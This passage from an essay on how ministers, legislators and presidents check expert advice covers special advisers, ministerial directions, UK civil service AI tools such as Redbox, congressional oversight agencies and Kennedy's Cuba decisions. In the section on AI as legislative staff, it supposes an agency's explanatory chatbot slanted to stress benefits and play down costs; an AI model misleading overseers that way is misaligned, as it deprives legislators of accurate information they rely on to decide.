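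Wilson turned such arrangements into a regular system in 1974, and every government since has had special advisers. They are temporary civil servants, chosen by the minister, who normally leave office when the minister does. Under a 2010 act they may not authorise spending, manage permanent officials or use ministers' legal powers. They can ask questions, comment on a submission and tell the minister not to sign it.

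Most special advisers have not been subject experts like Abel-Smith. In *Special Advisers* (2014), Ben Yong and Robert Hazell counted more than 600 people who had held the job since 1979, many of whom had come from party politics rather than from the field their department dealt with. A cabinet minister usually had about two, too few to check the work of several thousand officials, and they spent much of their day on the press and the party. The former advisers who described handling 30 to 50 briefs a day were reading each one for a few minutes, much as the minister would.

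Advisers are still useful because they know things officials do not. An adviser may know that the minister promised backbenchers the opposite last month, or that a charity the brief does not mention is furious. Advisers also hear from outsiders who have failed to get a hearing from the department. This helps a minister notice trouble, but advisers are less good at supplying another answer, because that takes time and the department holds the figures.

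Counter-staff must also answer to the minister they serve. Sajid Javid's advisers as chancellor were independent of Treasury officials but not of the prime minister, Boris Johnson. In August 2019 Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, dismissed one of them, Sonia Khan, without telling Javid first. The following February, Johnson told Javid that he could remain chancellor only if he replaced all his advisers with a team shared with Downing Street, and Javid resigned.

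### Making the minister overrule an objection in writing

A ministerial direction deals with the opposite case, in which officials see the problem but the minister wants to go ahead. Each permanent secretary is also the department's accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for its spending. In that role, the permanent secretary must object to spending that lacks legal authority, falls short of the standards Parliament expects, offers poor value for money or cannot be delivered as planned. If the minister insists, the permanent secretary asks for a written instruction. The minister signs it and takes responsibility, the permanent secretary carries it out, and the auditors and the committee get copies.

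In 1991 Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary of Britain's overseas aid department, objected to spending £234 million of aid on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was a bad way to produce electricity. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. Auditors and MPs took up the case, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful, because the law allowed Hurd to fund only sound development and his officials had advised that the dam was unsound. Lankester's objection did not stop the payment in 1991, but without it the campaigners who sued would have had a much weaker case.

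In 2015 Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers directed him to pay, and the charity closed within weeks. In 2022 Matthew Rycroft of the Home Office told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he could not show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough others to be worth the money. She directed him to proceed. A new government cancelled the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at about £700 million. Four people had gone to Rwanda, all of them volunteers.

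A direction leaves a minister free to refuse advice, and in a sense protects that freedom, since the official must then obey, but it changes the consequences of refusing. The request for a direction also gives the minister a warning that is hard to mistake for routine caution. In the cheap-talk model, an adviser loses nothing by sending a message, so the minister has to discount it. A permanent secretary who asks for a direction loses some goodwill, which makes the request more believable than a paragraph on risks.

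Officials rarely ask for ministerial directions, except in emergencies such as the spring of 2020, when nobody had time to work out whether the pandemic loan schemes were good value. This may be because ministers drop bad ideas when a permanent secretary mentions asking for a direction, much as Weber hoped that ministries would explain themselves before an inquiry was needed. Or permanent secretaries may not dare to ask. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, leaned towards the second explanation in 2016, when it warned that officials had stronger incentives to satisfy ministers than to insist on value for money. A count of directions cannot settle the question, because conversations that ended with the minister backing down left no public record.

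Directions also cover only objections on those four grounds that an official has noticed and is willing to put in writing. They would not have helped Crossman in his dispute over planning, or a minister whose brief leaves out the cheapest option.

### Humphrey and Redbox

In January 2025 the British government launched a set of AI tools for civil servants and named it Humphrey, after Sir Humphrey Appleby. According to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*, the set included Consult, which sorts thousands of responses to a public consultation, a job that had taken months and cost about £100,000 each time. Parlex searches decades of parliamentary debates, Lex helps with legal research, and Redbox, named after the box that carries briefings to the minister, helps prepare them.

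Redbox let officials upload documents and ask a language model to summarise, search or redraft them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed the Cabinet Office, No 10 and itself as users of the central version, in which officials could choose among several companies' models. The Department for Business and Trade developed its own version from the code. About 200 people took part in its trial from December 2024 to March 2025, and by February around 50 were using the tool on a given day, according to *DBT*, the system's official transparency record. This version generated text with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in early 2024 and the department accessed through Amazon's cloud service.

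The department planned to evaluate the trial with surveys before and after it, a week-long diary in which participants recorded how they used the tool and how much time they thought it saved, interviews with some of them, and a usage dashboard. It would then combine the results in a cost-benefit analysis. This is a reasonable way to find out whether staff like a tool and where they use it, but it relies heavily on people's own estimates of time saved, and none of the listed methods compares finished submissions with the documents behind them. An official who never learned that a summary had left out something important could not report the omission in a diary or an interview.

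The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which evaluated the tool's benefits, challenges and staff attitudes, appeared on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. By then the central team had retired its Redbox code, the department had renamed its own version DBT Assist, and the government had merged the department into a larger one. A minister who waited for this evidence before letting officials draft with such a tool would have received it after the trial version had been replaced.

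The same department also tested Microsoft's Copilot with 1,000 staff. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users saved a little time, chiefly on written work, but that the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity. Even so, if papers become easier to write, departments may send ministers more of them, and ministers will have no more time in the evening to read them.

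In *Department for Business and Trade*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister Dearden (2026) said that the department's officials used the AI tools Copilot and DBT Assist for first drafts, summaries and research. The department's policy requires a human to review or approve what the tools produce and holds individuals accountable for accuracy. It is not known how common this kind of drafting is in every ministry. After a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence has no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

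### Who chooses what the brief leaves out

According to the business department's record, Redbox "may influence and shape the decision-making process" by selecting and presenting material. Following one question through the system helps show where the selection happens.

An official chooses which documents to upload. The software cuts them into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the official asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, measures how similar it is to each passage, and gives the language model the closest ones. The developers set a minimum similarity of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match, to keep out irrelevant material. The model writes an answer from these passages, with page references, and the official checks it and edits it into the submission.

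Suppose the official uploads twelve documents about a plan to guarantee loans to exporters and asks for the main risks. The ninth document mentions in passing that a third of the firms in an earlier scheme had stopped exporting within two years. This is a serious risk, but the sentence uses none of the usual words for risk, and its passage scores 0.61, too low for the model to receive it. The answer lists five other risks, all with correct references, so an official who follows the department's advice to verify everything will check those references and find nothing wrong.

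Checking references shows whether a summary's claims are true but not whether it leaves something out, and a missing fact was central to the Ranger 68 case. A rule that makes individuals accountable for accuracy does not reveal omissions either. The department tested the retrieval intensively and gave users a button for reporting incomplete answers, but users have to suspect an omission before they press it. Someone who already knows the subject may well suspect one, but a generalist in the second month of a new job, who gains most from a quick summary, is the least likely to do so.

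Three groups now share a choice that used to belong to the drafting official and their superiors. The official picks the documents and the question, and still has the most influence. The department's developers set the threshold and instructions for every brief written with the tool, and policy officials would not normally think to question them. The supplier's training affects which of two true points the model tends to put first. Park found that, in business advice, the vendor's training limits how far an organisation can change a model's priorities. This probably applies here too, although those priorities have less scope to affect a summary of documents than a recommendation.

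An official's quirks affect only the papers that official writes, while a threshold set slightly too high in an AI tool affects every paper in the same direction. Developers can correct such a fault once for everybody, whereas nobody can adjust the habits of several thousand drafters, but finding the fault depends largely on whether anyone is looking for it. A critic quoted in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a copy of a Guardian report, wanted the government to keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes so that it could periodically reconsider using it. In the same report, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti recalled Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system whose errors led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people. The Post Office had trusted Horizon's figures over the word of the people who ran the branches.

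The business department stores a copy of every interaction with the AI tool Redbox, so the log shows which documents officials uploaded and what they asked. When officials draft from memory and a filing cabinet, nobody can tell later what they did not look for. Developers, evaluators and some senior data staff can request access to the log, but the department's list does not mention ministers. If ministers could read it, officials might become more thorough, or they might put their awkward questions to a tool that keeps no record.

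In her lecture, Romeo described Carltona as "the core principle under which the Civil Service operates today", so the minister answers for a sentence in a brief, whoever wrote it. That becomes awkward if the official asked to explain the sentence can only reply that the draft came out that way and the references were correct.

### Whether a minister with such a tool has counter-staff

DBT Assist now includes a Submissions Checker, which reviews a draft before it goes to the minister. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who called it "an independent pair of eyes" and praised it for challenging the clarity of an argument and its evidence, and for stopping papers from coming back for corrections.

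The checker may well improve submissions, but it works for the officials and is independent only of the person who wrote the draft, whereas counter-staff answer to the minister. A barrister who rehearses a case with a colleague also gets an independent opinion, but the colleague is not helping the judge. The checker could even make the minister's task harder, because clumsy reasoning and odd figures are among the few signs of trouble that a hurried reader can spot, and the software removes them from sound and unsound papers alike. Whether it makes the task harder depends on how often a muddled paper reflects a muddled policy, and on whether the official who sees the criticism fixes the policy or only the wording.

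A minister or special adviser could use the same kind of software to check the submission. This would help with the shortage of time, which has been special advisers' great weakness. Someone with forty papers to read is unlikely to read the annexes, but a language model can read them all in minutes and list the points where the summary differs from them. It could also list options that appear in the evidence but not in the recommendations. David Davis, who suspected "information control" in the layered summaries he received, could have used it to check them.

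Ministers have begun to consult AI. In 2025 New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked it why small British firms were slow to adopt AI, what terms such as "quantum" meant, and which podcasts he should appear on. Answering the first question was his department's job. ChatGPT gave him another answer without the department's sign-off process, though it had access only to public information.

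That is the main limit on any tool the minister uses alone, and it reflects Weber's distinction between technical knowledge and official information. Software gives the minister plenty of technical knowledge, but to provide official information it needs the department's files, including letters that nobody summarised and drafts containing options that were later removed. A tool that could search these would have found the company's letters about Ranger 68. Officials would have good reasons to resist giving a minister such access, since people write less candidly when they expect their drafts to be read, and much of the frank argument would probably move to conversation.

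The minister would also need some say over how the tool works. If the department's developers write its instructions and choose its model, officials are in effect appointing the minister's adviser. Special advisers avoid this problem because the minister picks them. If the official's checking tool and the minister's reading tool use the same model, the two are likely to miss the same points.

Someone outside the government can also take a minister's adviser away, as Johnson took Javid's. In June 2026 an American government order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes the resulting worry in Britain about depending on American technology. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had complained earlier that month, in *Rewiring the state* (2026),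 that the public sector relied on a few large suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. In July the committee cited the American restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Departments can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier, as the central Redbox did when it offered officials a choice of models. The skill of reading files takes longer to replace. Officials who lose the tool for a week can go back to the documents only if they have learned to work from them, and new recruits may never have had to.

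## The United States Congress and its expert staff

The United States Congress has gone much further than British ministers in hiring experts of its own. Its members employ more than 10,000 aides in their offices and committees, and several research agencies work for Congress alone. The members are still generalists. A representative may have to vote on pesticides, bank capital and submarines in one week, and officials who have spent years on each subject will have written much of the available material on it.

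Congress creates and funds agencies and can summon their officials, much as Weber wanted the Reichstag to do, although in Congress the majority normally decides whom to summon. But no member can follow the work of some two million civil servants. Much American research on Weber's problem is therefore about how a legislature can control agencies without watching them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

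By the early 1980s many political scientists complained that Congress neglected oversight, because members seemed to spend little time checking how agencies carried out the law. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics were looking for only one kind of oversight. In a police patrol, a committee inspects a sample of an agency's work for trouble, through hearings, audits and field visits. In a fire alarm system, Congress gives citizens and organised groups the means to examine agency decisions and complain about them, and it acts when they complain.

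Suppose an agency decides 50,000 farm loan applications a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. A committee that reads 200 files should expect to find about two of these mistakes. The 500 farmers know the agency turned them down, and some will write to their representatives. But farmers who wrongly received loans will keep quiet, so mistakes that hurt nobody in particular go unreported unless somebody checks the files.

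In *Abdication or Delegation?* (1999), McCubbins explained that politicians have their own reasons to prefer alarms. A member who goes looking for trouble may spend weeks on a problem no voter cares about, while one who waits for complaints knows that the problem matters to someone and can take credit for fixing it. He also argued that members don't need to master technical details, as long as they can tell whether an agency is serving their interests.

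Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found signs that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that this oversight significantly changes what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for it. Researchers know less about what happens between a complaint and a response. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that scholars had explained the procedures for controlling agencies far better than why individual legislators decide to step in.

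### Procedures that let outsiders watch

Complaints are of little use if people hear about a decision too late. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and give reasons for its final decision. People harmed by the rule can usually sue. Lawyers tend to defend these steps on grounds of fairness. In 1987 McCubbins, the economist Roger Noll and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that they also give politicians control. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, their 1989 paper, restated the argument that procedures steer an agency towards the wishes of the coalition that passed the law, even if the coalition's members never learn what the agency is doing.

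When an agency writes a rule on truck brakes, it has to announce its plans, so it cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has many supporters. Trucking companies, insurers and safety campaigners send in comments. A good comment takes work, so members of Congress can learn from the comments who cares about the rule and how much. Each stage also takes time, which gives an unhappy group a chance to call a friendly senator.

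Congress can tilt these procedures towards the people it wants to help, which McCubbins calls stacking the deck. The burden of proof is probably its strongest tool. A company that wants to sell a new drug must prove that the drug is safe and effective. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a new chemical was hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins wrote that by 1999 comparatively few new drugs were reaching the American market, while the agency had regulated almost none of some 50,000 chemicals, apart from those that posed an imminent risk. Congress strengthened the chemicals law in 2016.

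Controlling an agency in advance matters because Congress often cannot undo its decisions later. Suppose the strictness of air pollution rules runs from 0 to 100. The House wants 70, the Senate 50 and the president 30, and there are no rules yet. All three prefer 50 to 0, so a law that aims at 50 can pass. The agency then sets the rules at 35. The House and Senate want to return to 50, but the president prefers 35 and vetoes their bill. If the agency goes down to 20, all three want a correction, but the president will accept nothing above 40, because 40 is as far from 30 as 20 is. Leaving veto overrides aside, McCubbins and colleagues conclude that even perfect monitoring would not restore the original bargain.

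### Who complains, and who writes the record

Fire-alarm oversight works best for people who know that a decision affects them and have the resources to say so. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 public comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that re-regulated American finance, and identified over 6,000 organisations among the commenters. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use their wording in the documents explaining the final rules. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Legal and technical skill accounted for a large share of the difference, while campaign donations did not seem to matter much.

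One of these rules capped the fees that banks charge shops for debit card payments. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets were exempt, but they feared that the cap would become the norm and asked for a separate scale of fees. Federal Reserve officials held individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo while writing the rule. They held none with a small bank and did not adopt the small banks' proposal.

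Stacking the deck can also fail. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) examined the comments on a reform of how much Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays physicians. The agency responded more to the physicians who expected to lose money than to those whom the reform was supposed to benefit. McCubbins conceded that lopsided participation does not hurt members of Congress politically, because groups that fail to comment are unlikely to matter in elections either. So fire alarms may keep agencies doing what politicians want and still serve the public badly.

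Agencies also write most of what their overseers read. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that review of the written record encourages agencies to put effort into a paper trail that will survive a lawsuit rather than into better decisions. A recent revision of the air standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

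An agency can also withhold an estimate from Congress. In 2003 the Bush administration told Congress that a new Medicare drug benefit would cost $400 billion, although Richard Foster, the health department's chief actuary, had estimated more than $500 billion, as FindLaw recounts. Foster later testified that his superior had threatened to dismiss him if he gave Congress his numbers. The benefit cost less than forecasters had expected, so Foster's estimate was not necessarily the better one. But members voted without knowing that the department's own expert disagreed with the estimate they had been given.

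### Learning from an expert without being one

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, accept Weber's point that officials know more, and ask when legislators can still learn enough from someone else's report to choose as they would have chosen with full knowledge. They relax the cheap-talk model's assumptions that lying carries no penalty and that nobody can check a claim. Their listener can learn something if the speaker faces a penalty for lying, if a third party may verify the claim, if somebody visibly had to spend resources to act, or if the speaker probably wants what the listener wants. If none of these holds, the listener learns nothing. These conditions require the listener to understand the speaker's situation, but not the subject.

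Their numerical example can be retold with pesticide rules, on a scale from 0 (lax) to 1 (strict). Congress wants 0.5, and the current policy is 0.2. An agency that wants 0.1 proposes it in a document so technical that Congress cannot tell where on the scale it lies. If Congress considers every point equally likely, it expects the proposal to be 0.25 away from what it wants on average, which is closer than the current policy at 0.3 away. Congress therefore accepts the proposal and ends up with a policy 0.4 away from what it wants.

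Now a farm lobby that has read the document tells Congress that the proposal is an improvement. Congress believes there is an 80% chance that the lobby wants 0.5 and a 20% chance that it wants 0.1. The lobby actually wants 0.1 and is lying. Congress expects the proposal to be only about 0.17 away, so it accepts with more confidence than before and is just as wrong.

Finally, suppose an auditor has a one in four chance of revealing what the proposal does, and a lobby caught lying loses its access to members, which it values at 0.4. The expected loss from lying is then 0.1. The most the lobby can gain by lying is also 0.1, the distance from 0.2 to 0.1, so it has no reason to lie. It reports that the proposal is worse than the current policy, and Congress rejects it.

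| Arrangement | Distance Congress expects | What happens | Distance Congress gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress has only the proposal | 0.25 | Accepts | 0.40 |
| Proposing costs the agency 0.05 | 0.24 | Accepts | 0.40 |
| Proposing costs the agency 0.10 | – | Agency proposes nothing | 0.30 |
| Lobby supports it, no penalty for lying | 0.17 | Accepts | 0.40 |
| Same lobby, expected penalty of 0.10 | 0.35 | Rejects | 0.30 |

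Because proposing a policy costs the agency 0.05, it would not bother with a tiny change, so Congress can rule out any proposal within 0.05 of the current policy. Congress still can't infer the direction of the change, and in this example what it learns isn't enough to change its mind. The penalty helps Congress much more, because it leads a group on the agency's side to report honestly.

Lupia and McCubbins think that lobbyists in Washington face a similar penalty, since members have little time and may not see a lobbyist again after a misleading briefing. Rival groups also have a motive to expose each other. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on their work, observes that organised interests have the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to lose, while unorganised ones have neither. If so, Congress can most safely believe complaints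 from the groups that already complain the most. Helping poorer groups with their comments would not fully solve this, because a group that appears once has little to lose by exaggerating.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The auditor in the example must be able to read the technical document and willing to tell Congress what is in it. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for such work in 1972. It answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Committees asked it for studies, and it produced about 750 with a staff that reached about 200. For a typical study, it assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, sent drafts out for review, and set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

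In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, wrote a paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. He concluded that a near-perfect defense was so unlikely that neither public expectations nor national policy should be based on it. Pentagon officials demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it, and they backed Carter.

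Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said it duplicated the work of other offices, delivered reports after the relevant votes, and leaned towards the Democrats. They had a point about speed, since a full study often took more than a year. Some Republicans defended the office, and the House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget provided only enough money to close it, and it shut on 29 September 1995.

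Congress could defund OTA without showing that its work was wrong. The balanced board protected OTA's neutrality but not its budget. OTA's benefits were spread over all 535 members, so few of them had a strong reason to fight for it, and the committee chairs who had commissioned its studies had just lost their positions. Experts who answer to the decision-maker avoid one kind of dependence, but the decision-maker can stop listening to them, and mainly the experts themselves would notice the loss.

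### Two offices that survived

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over spending, because Congress had relied on the president's budget office for its numbers. In Niskanen's model only the bureau knows the true costs, but CBO gives Congress, the sponsor, a separate estimate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which dates from 1921, audits agencies and investigates how well programmes work. Lupia and McCubbins count it among the "verifier" agencies.

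| | OTA | CBO | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Long studies of technology | Cost estimates and budget forecasts | Audits and investigations |
| Staff | About 200 at its peak | Under 300 | More than 3,000 |
| Head's term | Six years | Four years | One term of 15 years |
| Who could remove the head | The office's board | Either chamber | Congress as a whole, for cause |

CBO has often annoyed the majority party. In 1994 it ruled that the premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look much bigger. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. That summer some Republicans tried to abolish its budget analysis division, and the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

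The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was probably safer than the Office of Technology Assessment because Congress cannot easily work without it. No bill ever needed a technology assessment to pass, but the law requires a CBO cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, whether or not the sponsor likes the result. Under the budget rules, members can also object to bills that exceed spending limits.

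GAO's head has the most secure job of the three, but the office still depends on Congress for money and on agencies for files. Congress cut its staff by more than a third in the 1990s. In 2025, while GAO was finding that the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, House appropriators proposed cutting its budget roughly in half. The final law left the budget about level. GAO has a legal right to agency records. But when it sued Vice President Cheney in 2002 for the records of his energy task force, a judge held that it lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal.

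### What staff add, and what they get wrong

The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower tested whether congressional staff and money change who is in control. They studied the executive orders that presidents issued from 1905 to 2013. These orders let a president change policy without a new law, so one would expect presidents to issue fewer when the opposing party controls Congress and can retaliate. Bolton and Thrower found that they did so only when Congress had substantial staff and money.

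It makes sense that staff would help Congress retaliate against an executive order, because someone has to notice the order, understand it and draft a response. But Congress gained most of its professional staff after a reorganisation in 1946, when much else about American government was also changing, so the link could be a coincidence. *Checks in the Balance*, a later book, makes that less likely by also comparing state legislatures, whose resources differ widely at any one time. The House cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, the year the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

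More staff can also mean more people between members and the facts. In 2016 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides, and about a hundred answered. They asked the aides what share of people in their own state or district supported five policies, including background checks on all gun sales and limits on carbon dioxide emissions, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. 92% of the aides underestimated support for background checks, including every Republican aide and more than 85% of the Democratic ones. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged their constituents' views more, and aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

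Aides can misjudge public opinion without intending to mislead anyone. An aide who meets lobbyists all week can mistake their views for those of constituents. The member has trouble noticing the mistake because the same aides sort the mail and arrange the meetings. The sample was small, though, and aides were counted as wrong when their estimates differed from what people tell pollsters. That same year, Maine voters rejected a referendum on background checks and Nevada voters passed one by less than a point. Some aides may have been guessing how people would vote after a campaign, which is arguably what members need to know.

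### Judges as the new interpreters

Congress also relies on agencies to work out what its laws mean. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Caputo reports that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote it, remarked in the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

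Judges are also dilettantes in Weber's sense. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave the example of deciding whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law. The majority answered that judges are trained to interpret statutes and may still learn from an agency's reasoning. Each side is partly right, since some disputes over a word are about grammar and others are about chemistry.

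Congress can still give an agency discretion by clearly saying so in the law. But it must then foresee which words will be disputed, and Caputo points out that it often finds out only when a lawsuit raises the question years later. Drafters who know the subject therefore matter more than they did before 2024. In June 2026 the Court also ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This will probably make those officials less willing to tell Congress things the president would rather keep quiet.

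### AI as legislative staff

Caputo proposes that Congress use AI to inspect rulemaking systematically. A database would hold each major rule and its full record. Staff could question it in ordinary language, asking, for example, which assumptions drive a cost estimate or which alternatives the agency considered. The system could also learn what each member cares about and flag relevant rules before anyone complains. Police-patrol oversight would then take much less work.

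Assumptions are worth questioning because they are easy to miss and can decide the result. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and brings benefits of $160 million in ten years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those benefits are worth $119 million today and the rule passes, but at 7% they are worth $81 million and it fails. Federal guidance has long used both rates. A member who knows no economics can understand that the case for the rule depends on how much weight future benefits get, and can have an opinion about that weight.

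Caputo says that AI cannot make legislators want to oversee agencies, and some prefer to leave unpopular choices to officials and blame them afterwards. AI also cannot fix Congress's shortage of attention or its political dysfunction. He warns that an agency could slant its own explanatory chatbot by stressing benefits and playing down costs, and that companies that build these systems could gain leverage over the agencies using them. Like a minister's own AI tool, the chatbot could search only the material officials had given it, so it would have shown Congress the official Medicare estimate but not Foster's. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, adds that standard checks on AI-assisted decisions help today's overseers, but later governments can also learn from those checks what will pass.

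Congressional offices have so far used AI in more ordinary ways. Since 2022 all House staff have been able to use a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law. In 2023 the House obtained 40 ChatGPT licences for offices to experiment with. In March 2024 it barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because of the risk of leaking data, but in September 2025 it announced a trial of Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. The bill-comparison tool helps most with the dilettante problem, because a member can use it to check a sponsor's description of a bill against the law. Summaries of constituents' letters would save more time, but even a perfect summary would describe only the people who write, and the aides in the 2016 survey already had plenty of mail.

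Caputo suggests that GAO, CBO or the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could run the new system for Congress, and that a revived OTA could provide independent technical analysis. Reviving OTA would not take a new statute, because Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the act that created it.

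## Presidents, legislators and intelligence advice: Cuba, Iraq and Iran

An American president has far more experts to call on than any member of Congress. But when a matter is secret, only a few of them hear about it, and they may all work for the agency that wants to act. John F. Kennedy made a decision about Cuba under these conditions in April 1961. When he faced another in October 1962, he had many of the same advisers but organised them quite differently. Political scientists have compared the two decisions ever since.

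### Kennedy and Cuba

CIA officers began training Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro while Eisenhower was president. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, was responsible for the invasion plan and was the main person explaining it to Kennedy. Kennedy thought the first landing site too conspicuous, so within days Bissell's staff moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. About 1,400 exiles went ashore on 17 April 1961. Castro's forces beat them in three days and took nearly 1,200 prisoners.

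Other people in the government knew things that would have helped Kennedy. The CIA kept its own analysts out of the planning, and the secretary of state kept the plan from his department's intelligence bureau. The military chiefs told Kennedy that the original plan had a "fair" chance of success, and the officer who chose the word later said he had meant about 30%. Kennedy also believed that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but some 80 miles of difficult country separated the mountains from the new landing site. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected in memos but said little in the meetings, where nobody had the job of arguing against the plan. He wrote in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that he regretted not saying more.

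In October 1962 intelligence officers showed Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He assembled about a dozen advisers, later known as the ExComm, and many of them at first favoured an air strike. According to Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969), the advisers split into groups that wrote up the case for a strike and the case for a naval blockade. The groups then exchanged papers, criticised them and wrote replies. People spoke without regard to rank, and the president stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak more freely. He also brought in outsiders and a former ambassador to Moscow. Before settling on a blockade, he asked the general who would command the air strike whether it would destroy every missile, and the general could not promise that. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

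By the four tests, Kennedy was much better placed in 1962 than in 1961, mainly because he could get another answer and had people looking for faults in each one. But a lot besides procedure had changed. In 1961 the CIA had a finished plan and 1,400 armed men whom someone would have to disband if Kennedy said no. In 1962 no agency had staked so much on a single option, and everyone could look at the same photographs. Kennedy had also learned to distrust confident experts, which may have mattered more than any rule about meetings. The outcome also depended on Khrushchev, who might have responded differently.

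The ExComm also had less influence on the outcome than the story suggests. On 27 October Kennedy and a few advisers agreed to promise Khrushchev secretly that American missiles would leave Turkey, and most of the ExComm did not know. Debate could not reveal facts that no member knew. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the CIA's estimate, and those troops had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion.

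### Multiple advocacy and its critics

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, turned the lessons of such cases into advice for presidents. Since advisers will disagree anyway, he thought a president should organise their disagreement instead of suppressing it or leaving it to office politics. Under multiple advocacy, the president makes sure somebody argues for each interesting option, compensates for differences in the advocates' resources, and catches faults in the process before they affect the choice. Two of George's students later scored both Cuba decisions against a psychologist's rules for leading a group, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution. They found that Kennedy had broken most of the rules in 1961 and followed them in 1962.

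The arrangement needs several things that governments often lack. An advocate needs competence, staff, skill in argument and access to the president. A department responsible for carrying out a policy also carries extra weight, so two advocates with equal speaking time may have very unequal influence. The process takes time, and an international crisis makes debate more valuable while leaving less time for it. It also needs a neutral manager, usually the national security adviser. George doubted that anyone could easily protect the president's options while arguing for one of them, and suspected that McGeorge Bundy had tried to do both when Lyndon Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965.

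Its main benefit may be that it brings up questions nobody wants to raise. Under Nixon, only the Army wanted to keep biological weapons, and within the Army the support came mainly from the branch that specialised in them. The question had never reached a president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state was willing to face the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change. Nixon's staff ordered a formal study, and he renounced the weapons.

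The procedure resembles Weber's collegiate bodies, and officials can defeat it in some of the same ways. They can offer the president three options, two of them included only to be rejected, much as George Eustice warned. They can also argue well from poor information. Alexander George judged that Eisenhower's advisers debated intervention in Indochina in 1954 with unusual vigour, although none of them had an adequate analysis.

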